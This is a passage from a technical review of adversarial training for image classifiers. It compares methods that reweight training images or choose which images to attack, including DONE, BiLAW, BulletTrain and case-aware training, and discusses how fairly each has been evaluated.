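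Blocking makes adversarial loss a poor guide by lowering it on images that the network has learned to protect. It lowers most gradients too. Take the image from the earlier example, with a clean margin of 4, and let training reduce the largest drop in its margin from 6 to 3:

| Quantity | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 2.127 | 0.313 | 6.8 times |
| Error signal under attack | 0.881 | 0.269 | 3.3 times |
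| Input gradient under attack | 5.28 | 0.81 | 6.5 times |
| Input gradient on the clean image | 0.108 | 0.054 | 2 times |

The input gradients here are multiplied by the budget. The parameter gradient shrinks in proportion to the error signal if its other factors are fixed. At first, the parameter gradient falls less than the loss because the error signal starts close to its maximum. Once the loss is small, the error signal nearly equals the loss, so ranking blocked images by gradient length gives nearly the same order as ranking them by loss, apart from differences in the features.

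Blocking reduces the input gradient under attack by lowering the error signal and making the margin less sensitive to the input. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) predicts that this gradient will approach zero as adversarial training drives the loss down, though its theorems cover only the beginning of training. The input gradient of the margin excludes the error signal, so a drop in it would show directly that the network had become less sensitive around an image, but not which training images had caused the change.

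This is compatible with the finding by Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) that gradients don't vanish in adversarial training, because their result concerns training as a whole. Images that the network has not protected can keep the overall gradient large while the blocked ones contribute almost nothing.

Agreement is the one measure that doesn't have to shrink when an image's gradient is blocked, unless the gradient becomes exactly zero. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the gradients, so multiplying an image's gradient by 0.01 leaves the similarity unchanged. Agreement may not be reliable, though, because the gradients in adversarial training are scattered and can change direction abruptly after a small change in the weights. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) reports that, in a test within single batches, agreement was only slightly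 better than random selection on CIFAR-10.

Agreement also gives high scores to redundant images. Suppose the only images are C, 299 similar cats, and D, the only photograph of an unusual breed. All their gradients have length 0.01, and they all point in the same direction except D's, which is perpendicular to the rest. C's agreement with the total is then almost 1 and D's is about 0.003, so C ranks far above D even though it is much easier to replace.

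Gradient matching can replace all 300 cat images with one, because they are redundant. But it can also leave out D, which contributes only 0.01 to a total of length 3. The matching error would be about 0.3%, even if the network depends on D's small corrections to stay insensitive around that breed.

Averaging over training can recover part of what blocking hides, because a score like EasyCore's still includes any large gradients D produced before the network learned to protect it. Computing the score on a separate network also keeps later adversarial training from changing it. But a mislabelled image can have the same history of large gradients as D, and EasyCore would discard both.

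## Weights learned during training

GAIRAT and MAIL give the most weight to images with small margins, while EasyCore discards images with large gradients. These rules are all chosen before training begins. The alternative is to set a goal and find the weights by optimisation. Worst-case weighting searches for the weights that maximise the training loss, and the network is trained to reduce its loss under those weights. Bilevel weighting searches for the weights that give the trained network the lowest loss on held-out images.

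### Worst-case weighting

Ordinary adversarial training maximises the loss over perturbations. Worst-case weighting also maximises it over the weights:

min over θ of max over w of Σ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the adversarial loss of image i, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Moving weight from one image to another with a higher loss raises the total, so the total is highest when all the weight is on the highest-loss image. Training on that image alone is unstable, and the image may well be mislabelled.

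Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, avoid this by penalising unequal weights. They subtract r times the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights, and the maximum then has an exact solution:

wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/r) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/r)

For three images with losses of 0.1, 1 and 3, the weights are:

| Penalty r | Loss 0.1 | Loss 1 | Loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
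| 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Sow and colleagues train with r = 10 for 40 epochs, r = 1 for the next 10 and r = 0.1 for the last 10, because losses are less informative early in training.

For any value of r, the weights rank images in the same order as their adversarial losses. The optimisation only determines how strongly to favour high-loss images. Blocked images therefore get little weight, whether or not they are redundant, and mislabelled images get a lot. At r = 1, the weight is proportional to 1/p_y, so an image whose label has a probability of 0.02 under attack gets 47.5 times the weight of one whose label has a probability of 0.95.

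Worst-case weighting makes more sense for protecting the images that are easiest to attack than for improving average robust accuracy. Average robust accuracy counts all test images equally, but a real attacker could concentrate on the most vulnerable ones.

### The weighted minimax risk

Zeng and colleagues had this attacker in mind. They multiply each loss by a weight that shrinks as the probability margin grows:

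min over θ of Σ max over δ of exp(−α · margin(x + δ)) · L(x + δ)

For each batch, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the weighted loss, and the network then updates on the same weighted loss. The attack already computes the predictions needed for the margin, so the weights add very little computation. The weights change as the network changes, but α is set by hand, so they follow a fixed margin formula with a worst-case motivation, even though Zeng and colleagues call them learnable.

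To test it, they let the attacker choose test images with probabilities proportional to exp(−α · margin). The accuracies of an 18-layer network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, with α = 2 in both training and testing, were:

| Attacker | TRADES | Weighted TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses images uniformly | 53.38 | 54.10 |
| Favours low-margin images | 19.78 | 23.62 |
| Also uses the weighted loss in PGD | 17.14 | 19.79 |

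The attacker in the last row uses the weighting formula to construct the perturbations. This probably helps because the gradient of the weighted loss includes the gradient of the margin, which directs the attack towards the strongest wrong class.

Most of the weights' benefit against a selective attacker disappears when PGD uses a margin loss. When the attacker favoured low-margin images with α = 1, the weights raised accuracy from 33.36% to 36.36% under ordinary PGD, but only from 25.64% to 25.70% under the margin attack. With images chosen uniformly, the weighted model was slightly worse, at 48.95% compared with 49.50%.

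### Doubly robust reweighting

Sow and colleagues call their method DONE. Substituting the exact weights into the objective leaves a single quantity for the network to minimise:

r · log( average of exp(Lᵢ/r) )

DONE's objective approaches the average loss as r grows and the highest loss as r shrinks to zero. For each batch, DONE runs the attack, computes exp(Lᵢ/r) from each image's loss Lᵢ, and updates the network. It keeps a running average of these exponentials because a single batch gives a biased estimate of the gradient. The update also includes an estimate of how the best perturbation changes with the network's weights, which requires computing extra derivatives.

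Sow and colleagues tested 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows two of their three versions, which differ in how the attack takes its steps. "Weakest classes" means accuracy under PGD on the three most vulnerable of the ten classes:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | Weakest classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.10 | 49.29 | 28.35 | 45.22 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 81.60 | 49.53 | 31.24 | 40.90 |
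| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 37.45 | 41.10 |
| MAIL | 83.47 | 55.12 | 37.30 | 44.08 |
| DONE, gradient steps | 82.91 | 57.65 | 40.13 | 45.58 |
| DONE, sign steps | 81.68 | 58.71 | 40.27 | 44.41 |

DONE gains more than eight points over plain training under PGD, but at most 0.4 under AutoAttack, and the version with sign steps is slightly worse than plain training. DONE avoids the large drop seen with GAIRAT. Its gains under AutoAttack are larger on SVHN (from 46.27% to 49.13%) and STL-10 (from 32.58% to 34.59%), but there is no gain on a set of German traffic signs.

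The improvement on the weakest classes is the result most relevant to the method's purpose, but it was measured only with PGD. Nearly all of the average gain on CIFAR-10 disappears under AutoAttack, so much of this improvement might too.

### Weights that improve held-out performance

Bilevel weighting judges weights by their effect on images outside the training data. It sets aside a validation set and looks for

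the w that minimises L_val(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢLᵢ(θ)

L_val is the average adversarial loss on the validation set. The effect of an image's weight on L_val is much closer to the image's importance for final robustness, because setting the weight to zero is the same as removing the image. It can also show that an image is harmful, which worst-case weighting can't detect.

Solving the problem exactly would take a full training run for every choice of weights, so practical methods choose weights by their effect after only one update. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) traces this shortcut to work from 2018 and 2019 on ordinary training with wrong labels or unbalanced classes. Researchers now use bilevel weighting beyond image classifiers. For example, *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) applies it to choosing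 training data for language models.

Looking one update ahead gives a simple rule. If β is the learning rate, raising the weight of image j by a small amount moves the network by −β·gⱼ times that amount, where gⱼ is the image's parameter gradient. The validation loss therefore changes at the rate

−β · (g_val · gⱼ)

where g_val is the average validation gradient. The weight should rise if the two gradients point in similar directions and fall if they point in opposite ones. This is the agreement measure from the previous section, multiplied by the gradients' lengths and computed against held-out images. An image with a long gradient can therefore lose weight while one with a short gradient gains it.

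The rule also lowers the weight of the cat photograph labelled "dog", provided that the labels in the validation set are mostly correct. With the classes in the order cat, dog, frog, the photograph's prediction error is (0.95, −0.98, 0.03). A similar cat photograph in the validation set, with the right label, has an error of (−0.05, 0.02, 0.03). The dot product of the two errors is −0.066. For the last layer, the dot product of the gradients is this number times the dot product of the two feature vectors, which is positive for similar images, so the result is negative.

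### Mapping class margins to weights

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, applied this approach to adversarial training with a method called BiLAW. BiLAW trains a small network that converts an image's margins into a weight, instead of learning a separate weight for every image. The margins are the true class's probability minus the probability of each class. Images G and H have the same loss but different margins, (0, 0.05, 0.30) and (0, 0.175, 0.175), so they can get different weights. The zero marks the true class, so the weights can also differ between classes.

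Holtz and colleagues use all the margins because an attacked image doesn't always end up in the class with the smallest margin. On CIFAR-10, many did not, especially when the network was robust.

The upper level of the problem trains the classifier to minimise the weighted adversarial loss on training images. The lower level trains the weighting network to minimise the unweighted adversarial loss on validation images. BiLAW alternates between them:

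1. Compute weights for a batch of attacked training images, and take a trial step with the classifier.
2. Measure the trial classifier's adversarial loss on a validation batch, and adjust the weighting network to lower it.
3. Discard the trial step, recompute the weights, and take the real step from where the classifier started.

The method must attack the validation images as well as the training images and differentiate through the trial step. Training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD throughout took 104 hours on one graphics card. Using a single-step attack to train the weighting network cut this to 40 hours and lowered PGD accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.1%. Holtz and colleagues also trained a weighting network alongside a small classifier, then used it unchanged to train the wide network. This took about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training and reached 56.2%.

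### Results against strong attacks

The main results for the wide network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), were:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| TRADES | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 80.6 | 49.5 | 40.6 |
| GAIRAT | 84.7 | 56.8 | 43.4 |
| MAIL | 83.2 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| Weights directly from gradient agreement | 86.6 | 52.8 | 42.9 |
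| BiLAW | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

BiLAW improves on plain adversarial training by 3.4 points under AutoAttack, even though it sets aside 2,000 training images for validation and early stopping. With a smaller network, the gain was 2.4 points. These results are better than GAIRAT's, but Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images. Each accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the 1.5-point gain over TRADES could easily be chance.

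Part of BiLAW's advantage over TRADES also comes from the choice of baseline. The TRADES model in the table gives the robustness penalty a weight of 6. In an appendix, Holtz and colleagues report that a weight of 5 gives 86.9% clean accuracy, 57.6% under PGD and 52.0% under AutoAttack. BiLAW has almost no advantage over that model on clean images and none under PGD, though the difference under AutoAttack remains.

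On MNIST, plain adversarial training did better under AutoAttack in three of the four comparisons. Holtz and colleagues suspect that reweighting can put large weights on mislabelled or otherwise unusual MNIST images.

The version that sets weights directly from gradient agreement follows the one-step rule most closely, yet it is five points less robust under AutoAttack than plain training. One possible reason is that the agreement between a single image and a single validation batch can change a lot from one update to the next. BiLAW's weighting network averages out much of this noise because it has only about 1,500 parameters and applies the same function to every image.

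The choice of input mattered less than the argument for class margins suggests. When Holtz and colleagues replaced the class margins with the adversarial loss alone, PGD accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.9%. It fell to 54.6% with the ordinary probability margin, so a learned function of the loss did better than a learned function of that margin, at least under PGD. A learned function of the loss doesn't have to increase with the loss, so unlike DONE, it could give less weight to images with extremely high losses.

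### An attacker who knows the weights

Holtz and colleagues also tested whether knowing the weights helps an attacker. Their weight-aware attacker multiplies the loss by the weight that the weighting network would give the perturbed image, and maximises the product instead of the loss alone. For a small network trained with BiLAW, the accuracies under attack were:

| Attacker's knowledge | Accuracy |
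|---|---|
| None | 56.2 |
| A separately trained weighting network | 56.8 |
| The actual weighting network | 57.3 |

Knowing the weights made the attack slightly weaker. This is unsurprising, because the finished classifier doesn't use the weighting network to make predictions. An attacker succeeds by changing the classifier's prediction, and the loss measures that more directly than the product of the weight and the loss does.

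The test is therefore weak evidence of robustness. AutoAttack, which doesn't use the weights, reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 52.6%. The test also doesn't cover the attacker Zeng and colleagues had in mind, who uses the weights to choose which images to attack.

### Giving less weight to extreme perturbations

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive weights that fall as the loss rises, whereas DONE's weights rise with the loss. Their goal is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network correctly classifies an image after a random perturbation. A network can score well on this measure even if a few rare perturbations still fool it.

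PAT, the method of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, draws perturbed images at random, using 100 noisy gradient steps. In theory, the probability of drawing an image x′ is proportional to its probability under random noise multiplied by exp(c·L(x′)). High-loss perturbations therefore appear more often than they would under random noise, and a weight of exp(−c·L(x′)) corrects for this. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that, with these exact weights and enough samples of each image, the weighted gradient approaches the average gradient under random noise.

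Drawing many samples of every image would take too long, so PAT draws one per image and compares weights across the images in a batch. With the original constant, c = 0.42, an image with a loss of 0.05 would count about five times as much as one with a loss of 3.9, and the easiest images could dominate the update. PAT therefore lowers c to 0.001, which reduces the difference to 0.4%, so the weights it uses in practice are almost equal.

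The ablation compares PAT with and without these weights. The percentages below are for the strongest random noise in the tests and for 20-step PGD:

| Dataset and network | Noise, unweighted | Noise, weighted | PGD, unweighted | PGD, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | 79.81 | 80.62 | 32.15 | 32.53 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 79.25 | 82.19 | 31.99 | 31.94 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | 59.83 | 59.78 | 16.84 | 17.50 |
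| CIFAR-100, wide | 63.98 | 67.12 | 16.92 | 17.26 |

The weights appear to add about three points of probabilistic robustness in the wide networks and little in the smaller ones. Such tiny differences in weight seem unlikely to have this effect, and variation between runs may explain much of it. When Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir added the weights to single-step adversarial training of the wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 42.63%. This is more likely because catastrophic overfitting happened in one run and not the other than because of the weights. Adding the weights to ordinary PGD training gave mixed results.

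PAT also produces much lower worst-case robustness than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network had 45.80% accuracy under PGD when trained with PGD and 32.53% when trained with PAT. Nearly all of this drop comes from the way PAT draws perturbations, since the unweighted version had 32.15%. The experiments therefore don't show whether giving clearly less weight to high-loss images would improve or reduce worst-case robustness.

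### What the weights reveal

Sow and colleagues found that DONE gives large weights to images with partly hidden objects or confusing backgrounds, such as a deer with a car behind it. More than 90% of images of cats, the least robust class, had weights above 0.001, while about 70% of images of cars, the most robust class, had weights below 0.001. But DONE's weights are a fixed function of the loss, so they show only which images have high losses.

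BiLAW's weights are more informative because the method could have given hard images less weight. Instead, it gave them more weight. Cats and birds often got large weights, as did images with unusual poses, hidden objects or several objects, while ships and cars usually got small ones. The weights also correlated with those of MAIL and GAIRAT. This suggests that training on low-margin images, as a group, reduces adversarial loss on held-out images.

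That can be true even though Lee and colleagues improved robustness by removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10, because a group of examples can be useful on average even if its most extreme members do harm. BiLAW sometimes gives harmful and useful examples the same weight. For example, the cat labelled "dog" has the margins (−0.93, 0, −0.01), and so does a real dog that the network mistakes for a cat with the same probabilities.

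The choice of attack may also explain the disagreement, since Lee and colleagues saw the benefit only under an attack stronger than PGD. BiLAW learns its weights from validation losses under PGD, so it may give hard images more weight because they improve robustness to PGD in particular.

Because bilevel weighting looks only one update ahead, it can overlook the same images that a loss ranking misses because of blocking. Suppose image D is the only photograph of an unusual breed. Once the network has learned to resist attacks on D, the product of D's gradient and the validation gradient is close to zero, even if the network still needs D. A validation set of 1,000 images may also contain no examples of that breed.

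### Validation with a weak attack

A validation set protects against memorising the training images, but not against a weak attack. If a training update causes gradient masking, the validation loss under PGD falls as it would if the network had become less sensitive to perturbations. Bilevel weighting would then give more weight to the training images that caused the masking.

The version of BiLAW that sets weights directly from agreement fits this pattern. Compared with plain training, it was 0.8 points more accurate under PGD and 5.1 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Noisy weights could also have caused this, so the result doesn't prove that the weights rewarded masking.

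To test whether learned weights depend on the attack used to learn them, researchers could train two weighting networks, one using PGD on the validation images and the other using several strong attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Each network would set the weights for a new classifier, and the researchers would test both classifiers with an attack that neither network had used. If the second classifier were clearly more robust, the weights learned with PGD would partly reflect PGD's weaknesses rather than the importance of the images. A weighting network trained with a small classifier also works for a larger one, so the compute-heavy validation attacks would only have to run on the small classifier.

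## Choosing examples before the attack is computed

GAIRAT, MAIL and DONE weight an image by its step count, margin or loss under attack, so they have to attack the image before weighting it. By then most of the computation has happened. To save time, a method has to predict which images are worth attacking, either from the model's output on the clean image or from attacks in earlier epochs.

### The cost of a ten-step attack

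Training compute can be measured in forward-backward passes through the network per image. Each PGD step takes one pass to compute the input gradient, and the weight update takes one more. Training with a ten-step attack on every image therefore takes 11 passes per image, or 1,408 for a batch of 128. Attacking half of the batch and training on the other half unperturbed takes 5 + 1 = 6 passes per image on average, or 768 for the batch.

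Choosing the half has a cost too. A score based on the clean output needs a forward pass, which takes about a third of a full pass if computing the gradient takes twice as long as computing the loss, as Jiang and colleagues estimated. A score based on each image's parameter gradient needs at least one full pass. The average number of passes per image is then:

| Procedure | Scoring | Attack | Update | Total | Speedup |
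|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every image | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Attack a random half | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.83 |
| Attack half, chosen by clean output | 0.33 | 5 | 1 | 6.33 | 1.74 |
| Attack half, chosen by clean gradient | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1.57 |
| Attack every image, update on the highest-loss half | 0.33 | 10 | 0.33 | 10.67 | 1.03 |

*Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2022) tested a method like the one in the last row. The method attacks the images first, then updates the network on the half of the clean and attacked copies with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time for 200 epochs of training from 20,200 seconds to 19,771, or about 2%.

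A score that needs its own training run can take more time than it saves. Mendonça and colleagues also tried ranking images by learning stability, a measure from Dong and colleagues that requires training a network beforehand. With that run included, training on the better-ranked half of the images took 39,971 seconds, nearly twice as long as ordinary adversarial training on all of them.

### Predicting which images an attack will fool

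*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides images into three groups: outliers, which the model misclassifies even without an attack; boundary images, which it classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one; and robust images, which it classifies correctly even under attack.

An experiment on MNIST tested which groups of images need attacking. It first sorted the images with a ten-step attack, which saves no time but makes the groups accurate. Training with seven PGD steps on every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on the boundary images, accuracy never exceeded 40%. The best result without attacks on the outliers was one point higher than with attacks on every image, and the best without attacks on the robust images was 89.2%.

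BulletTrain predicts the groups from clean outputs. Its score is the variance of the model's class probabilities, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The cat photograph with probabilities of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 scores 0.19 when its label is "cat" and −0.19 when its label is "dog". Images with negative scores count as outliers. Of the rest, those with the highest scores count as robust, and BulletTrain sets the size of this group from the model's robust accuracy on recent batches. TRADES and MART compute the clean outputs anyway, so the score adds almost no computation.

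The variance is an imperfect measure of distance to the boundary. Image G, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, has a variance of 0.017, while image H, with 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, has a variance of 0.007. BulletTrain would therefore rank H as closer to the boundary, although H's logit margin is four times as large. This may matter little in practice, because Hua and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss and gradient length worked about as well.

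In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a wide residual network trained with ten PGD steps on boundary images, none on outliers, and zero to two on robust images. The accuracies below are percentages, with robustness measured by 20-step PGD, and the speedups come from actual training times:

| Training method | Share getting ten steps | Steps on robust images | Clean | PGD | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
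| TRADES | 100% | 10 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 1 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 26% | 0 | 87.50 | 52.10 | 2.7 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 28% | 2 | 85.89 | 56.35 | 2.2 |
| MART | 100% | 10 | 84.17 | 57.39 | 1 |
| MART with BulletTrain | 29% | 1 | 87.12 | 58.11 | 2.1 |
| MART with BulletTrain | 30% | 2 | 86.60 | 58.74 | 1.9 |

With two steps on the robust images, BulletTrain more than halves the 45-hour training time of TRADES and loses only 0.3 points of robustness. The two models performed almost identically under PGD with 100 and 1,000 steps. But extra PGD steps did not expose GAIRAT's weakness, so a different kind of attack would be a better check.

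The robust images seem to matter more here than they did on MNIST. Without attacks on them, TRADES loses 4.5 points of accuracy under attack, and attacking them with two steps each recovers nearly all of that. Blocking would make these images look unimportant, so the result is some evidence that training needs to keep attacking images the network already seems to classify robustly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points at the same time, and TRADES with a smaller robustness penalty gives a similar trade-off, with 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under attack. The score had probably also put some boundary images in the wrong group, so they were skipped too.

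More fundamentally, a score computed from clean outputs isn't distorted by blocking, but also can't detect it. In the earlier blocking example, the attack succeeded at first and failed after training, but the clean margin stayed the same. Such a score would also rank example B far above example A, though both reach the boundary at the same budget.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, try to measure sensitivity without running an attack. They alter each image by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it, and compute

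score = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / (‖x − x̃‖ + η)

where f gives the logits, x̃ is the altered image and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In each batch, the method attacks the 20–30% of images with the highest scores. Asante and colleagues report that robust accuracy on four image datasets matched or exceeded that of other methods, with the shortest training time among those they compared.

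They also prove that the score, measured within a neighbourhood of the image, never exceeds the network's largest rate of change there. However, a mirrored photograph usually differs from the original by far more than 8/255 at many pixels, which puts it well outside the region an attack can reach. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is sensitive inside that region.

### Scores carried over from earlier attacks

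Another way to get information about attacks cheaply is to reuse old ones. Fan, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Case-Aware Adversarial Training*, score an attacked image by the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. They then average this with the image's stored score:

new score = 0.5 · stored score + 0.5 · latest score

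If the stored score is 2 and the latest attack leaves a logit margin of 1, the new score is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. For each batch, the method is more likely to draw images with high scores, takes the same number from each class, and attacks every image it draws. Images left out of the batch keep their old scores.

Because the method attacks the whole batch, each update costs as much as in ordinary adversarial training. Any saving comes from needing fewer updates. Fan and colleagues measured how many hours an 18-layer network needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts for robustness:

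| Target | Ordinary adversarial training | Case-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 75% clean accuracy | 7.31 | 1.52 |
| 80% clean accuracy | 11.87 | 4.66 |
| 50% robust accuracy | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 55% robust accuracy | 2.09 | 1.33 |
| 60% robust accuracy | 7.50 | 2.37 |

The method reached 60% robust accuracy about three times as fast, but the times don't show which method would end up more robust. The accuracies are also hard to compare with those in other studies. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training peaked at about 52%, and Fan and colleagues don't give their perturbation budget.

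Batches of about 256 images worked best. With smaller batches, the method updates few scores at a time, so most of them are out of date. With larger ones, weighted sampling picks much the same images as random sampling would.

Old scores are a particular problem for images that depend on blocking. Once the network resists attacks on image D, the one photograph of an unusual breed, D's score is low and the method rarely draws it. If the network then becomes vulnerable to attacks on D again, the stored score stays low until the method next draws D.

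### Robustness on images that training never attacks

BulletTrain and case-aware training can return to any image later. Losch and colleagues instead chose which images to attack before training began and kept the others in the training set, unperturbed throughout. This shows how much robustness carries over from the attacked images to the others.

One set of experiments attacked only a single class of CIFAR-10 during training, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Without any adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero. Attacking only the cats raised it to 37.8% on the other nine classes, and attacking only the cars raised it to 17.1%. Similar classes didn't necessarily help each other most. Attacking birds gave 56% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking cars gave only 35%. When the budget doubled, attacking cats gave only 12.0% on the other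 classes.

To choose individual images, they trained an ordinary network and averaged the entropy of its predictions for each image over the epochs. They treated high-entropy images as hard and attacked those first. The accuracies of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Images attacked | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| 15,000 | 90.5 | 63.3 |
| 25,000 | 89.4 | 66.3 |
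| 50,000 | 89.2 | 69.0 |

Attacking half of the images preserved 96% of the robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues don't report training times, but they used a seven-step attack, so training takes 8 passes per image when every image is attacked and an average of 4.5 when half are. The entropy ranking also requires training the ordinary network, which adds one pass per image if it runs for the same number of epochs. The speedup would therefore be about 1.45 with the entropy ranking and 1.78 with a random half.

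The random half is the better choice on these figures, because it was also about as robust. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, random subsets of every size performed about as well as subsets of the hardest images, while subsets of the easiest images did much worse. Losch and colleagues conclude that diversity probably matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. Using a different score would not have changed much. On CIFAR-100, with 25,000 images attacked, robust accuracy was 38.0% with entropy, 38.1% with BulletTrain's score and 38.8% with a score based on how much an image's gradients vary.

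Hard images could even be the worst ones to attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, attacking only the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 left the network with no robustness, but attacking the easiest tenth or a random tenth did not. The failure resembled catastrophic overfitting, and using more, smaller PGD steps reduced it but did not eliminate it. Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues saw similar failures when they trained on hard images alone. Here, the other 45,000 images stayed in the training set without being attacked, so the network could learn ordinary features from them but not how to resist attacks.

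Attacking only part of the data can also produce robust features that are reusable on another task. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 while attacking 30% of the images, then kept its features and trained a new classifier on them for CIFAR-10. The result was close in robustness to a classifier whose features came from attacking all the data. The attacked images needed extra weight in the loss because the unattacked ones otherwise dominated the updates.

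### Evidence that selection beats chance

Ye and colleagues report the clearest advantage over random selection. In each batch, they attack a quarter of the images with ten PGD steps and also train on clean copies of the whole batch. They choose which images to attack either by sampling with probabilities proportional to 1/|logit margin| or by favoring images whose clean gradients agree with the batch average. For the first two epochs, they select images at random because the network's predictions aren't yet reliable.

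Taking the absolute value of the margin has the useful side effect that it can make a mislabelled example less likely to be selected. The cat photograph labelled "dog" has a clean logit margin of −3.86, and image G has a margin of 0.12. If both are in the same batch, G is about 33 times as likely as the photograph to be the first image selected. GAIRAT and MAIL would give the mislabelled photograph more weight than G.

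The accuracies of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 were:

| Images attacked | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| All | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| A random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| A quarter, by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| A quarter, by gradient agreement | 73.48 | 32.19 |

The margin rule beats random selection by ten points and also beats attacking every image. But some of the other figures are strange. The network trained without attacks keeps 11.55% accuracy, where a strong attack would normally leave almost none, so the test attack may be weak. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gives lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, whereas Losch and colleagues found that attacking fewer images raised it, so the random baseline may have been a poor run. On MNIST, the margin rule's advantage over random selection was only 2.3 points.

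Training sped up less than the pass count would suggest. Attacking a quarter of the images takes 2.5 passes and the two parts of the loss add 1.25, for a total of 3.75 instead of 11, which would make training about 2.9 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, the measured time fell from 256 minutes to 199, a speedup of only 1.3 times. BulletTrain's actual speedups were much closer to its predicted ones, so the gap probably comes from how Ye and colleagues implemented the selection or the attack.

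*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (Feng, Fan and Sun, 2025) also selects images by a margin-based score, but for fast adversarial training, which usually uses single-step attacks. The paper reports up to 76% higher efficiency than the best existing fast methods, along with better clean and robust accuracy, on datasets including the full ImageNet.

Choosing which images to attack saves less compute when the attack is short. Single-step training takes two passes per image, so skipping every attack would only halve the number of passes. If "76% more efficient" means 1.76 times as fast, the method could achieve it by attacking about 14% of the images. If it means 76% less time, the method would have to leave many images out of training. In either case, the speedup isn't evidence that the method's score picks better images than random selection would.

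### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a random subset of the same size, because attacking fewer images changes the results regardless of which images are chosen. For example, it usually raises clean accuracy. Without a random baseline, BulletTrain's results show that a network doesn't need ten attack steps on every image, but they don't show that choosing images by prediction variance works better than choosing them at random.

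The methods should also be compared at the same total computation, including scoring. Choosing half of the images by their clean outputs and attacking only those takes 6.33 passes per image. The same computation is enough for a five-step attack on all of the images, or for full training with 58% as many epochs. Hua and colleagues compared BulletTrain with a shorter attack on every image, using TRADES. The shorter attack had two steps, reached 50.56% accuracy under PGD and was 3.0 times as fast as the full attack. BulletTrain, with three steps on boundary images and two on robust ones, reached 55.93% at the same speed.

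Better single-step methods are a harder baseline for selective methods to beat. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast training methods using the same network and settings. None of them works by selecting images. On CIFAR-10, a single-step method called LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training. Multi-step PGD training with the same weight averaging reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds. To match LIET, a selective method would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as full PGD training and lose almost no robustness.

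Methods need to be tested with several random seeds because some fail only occasionally. In Pan and Yao's tests, the accuracy of the ELLE method over three runs had a standard deviation of 3.5 points under 10-step PGD and 25 points under AutoAttack, so a single run could have made it look either competitive or useless. Most of the other methods varied by less than one point, but many of the differences between importance measures are no larger than that.

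The final requirement is a strong attack that differs from the one used in training. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist of varied attacks, attacks adapted to the defence, and evidence that each attack has converged. This is especially important for methods that select by margin, given how far GAIRAT and MAIL fell when the attack changed.

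The four studies with detailed results meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Random subset | Equal computation | Several seeds | Strong, different attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No, only longer PGD |
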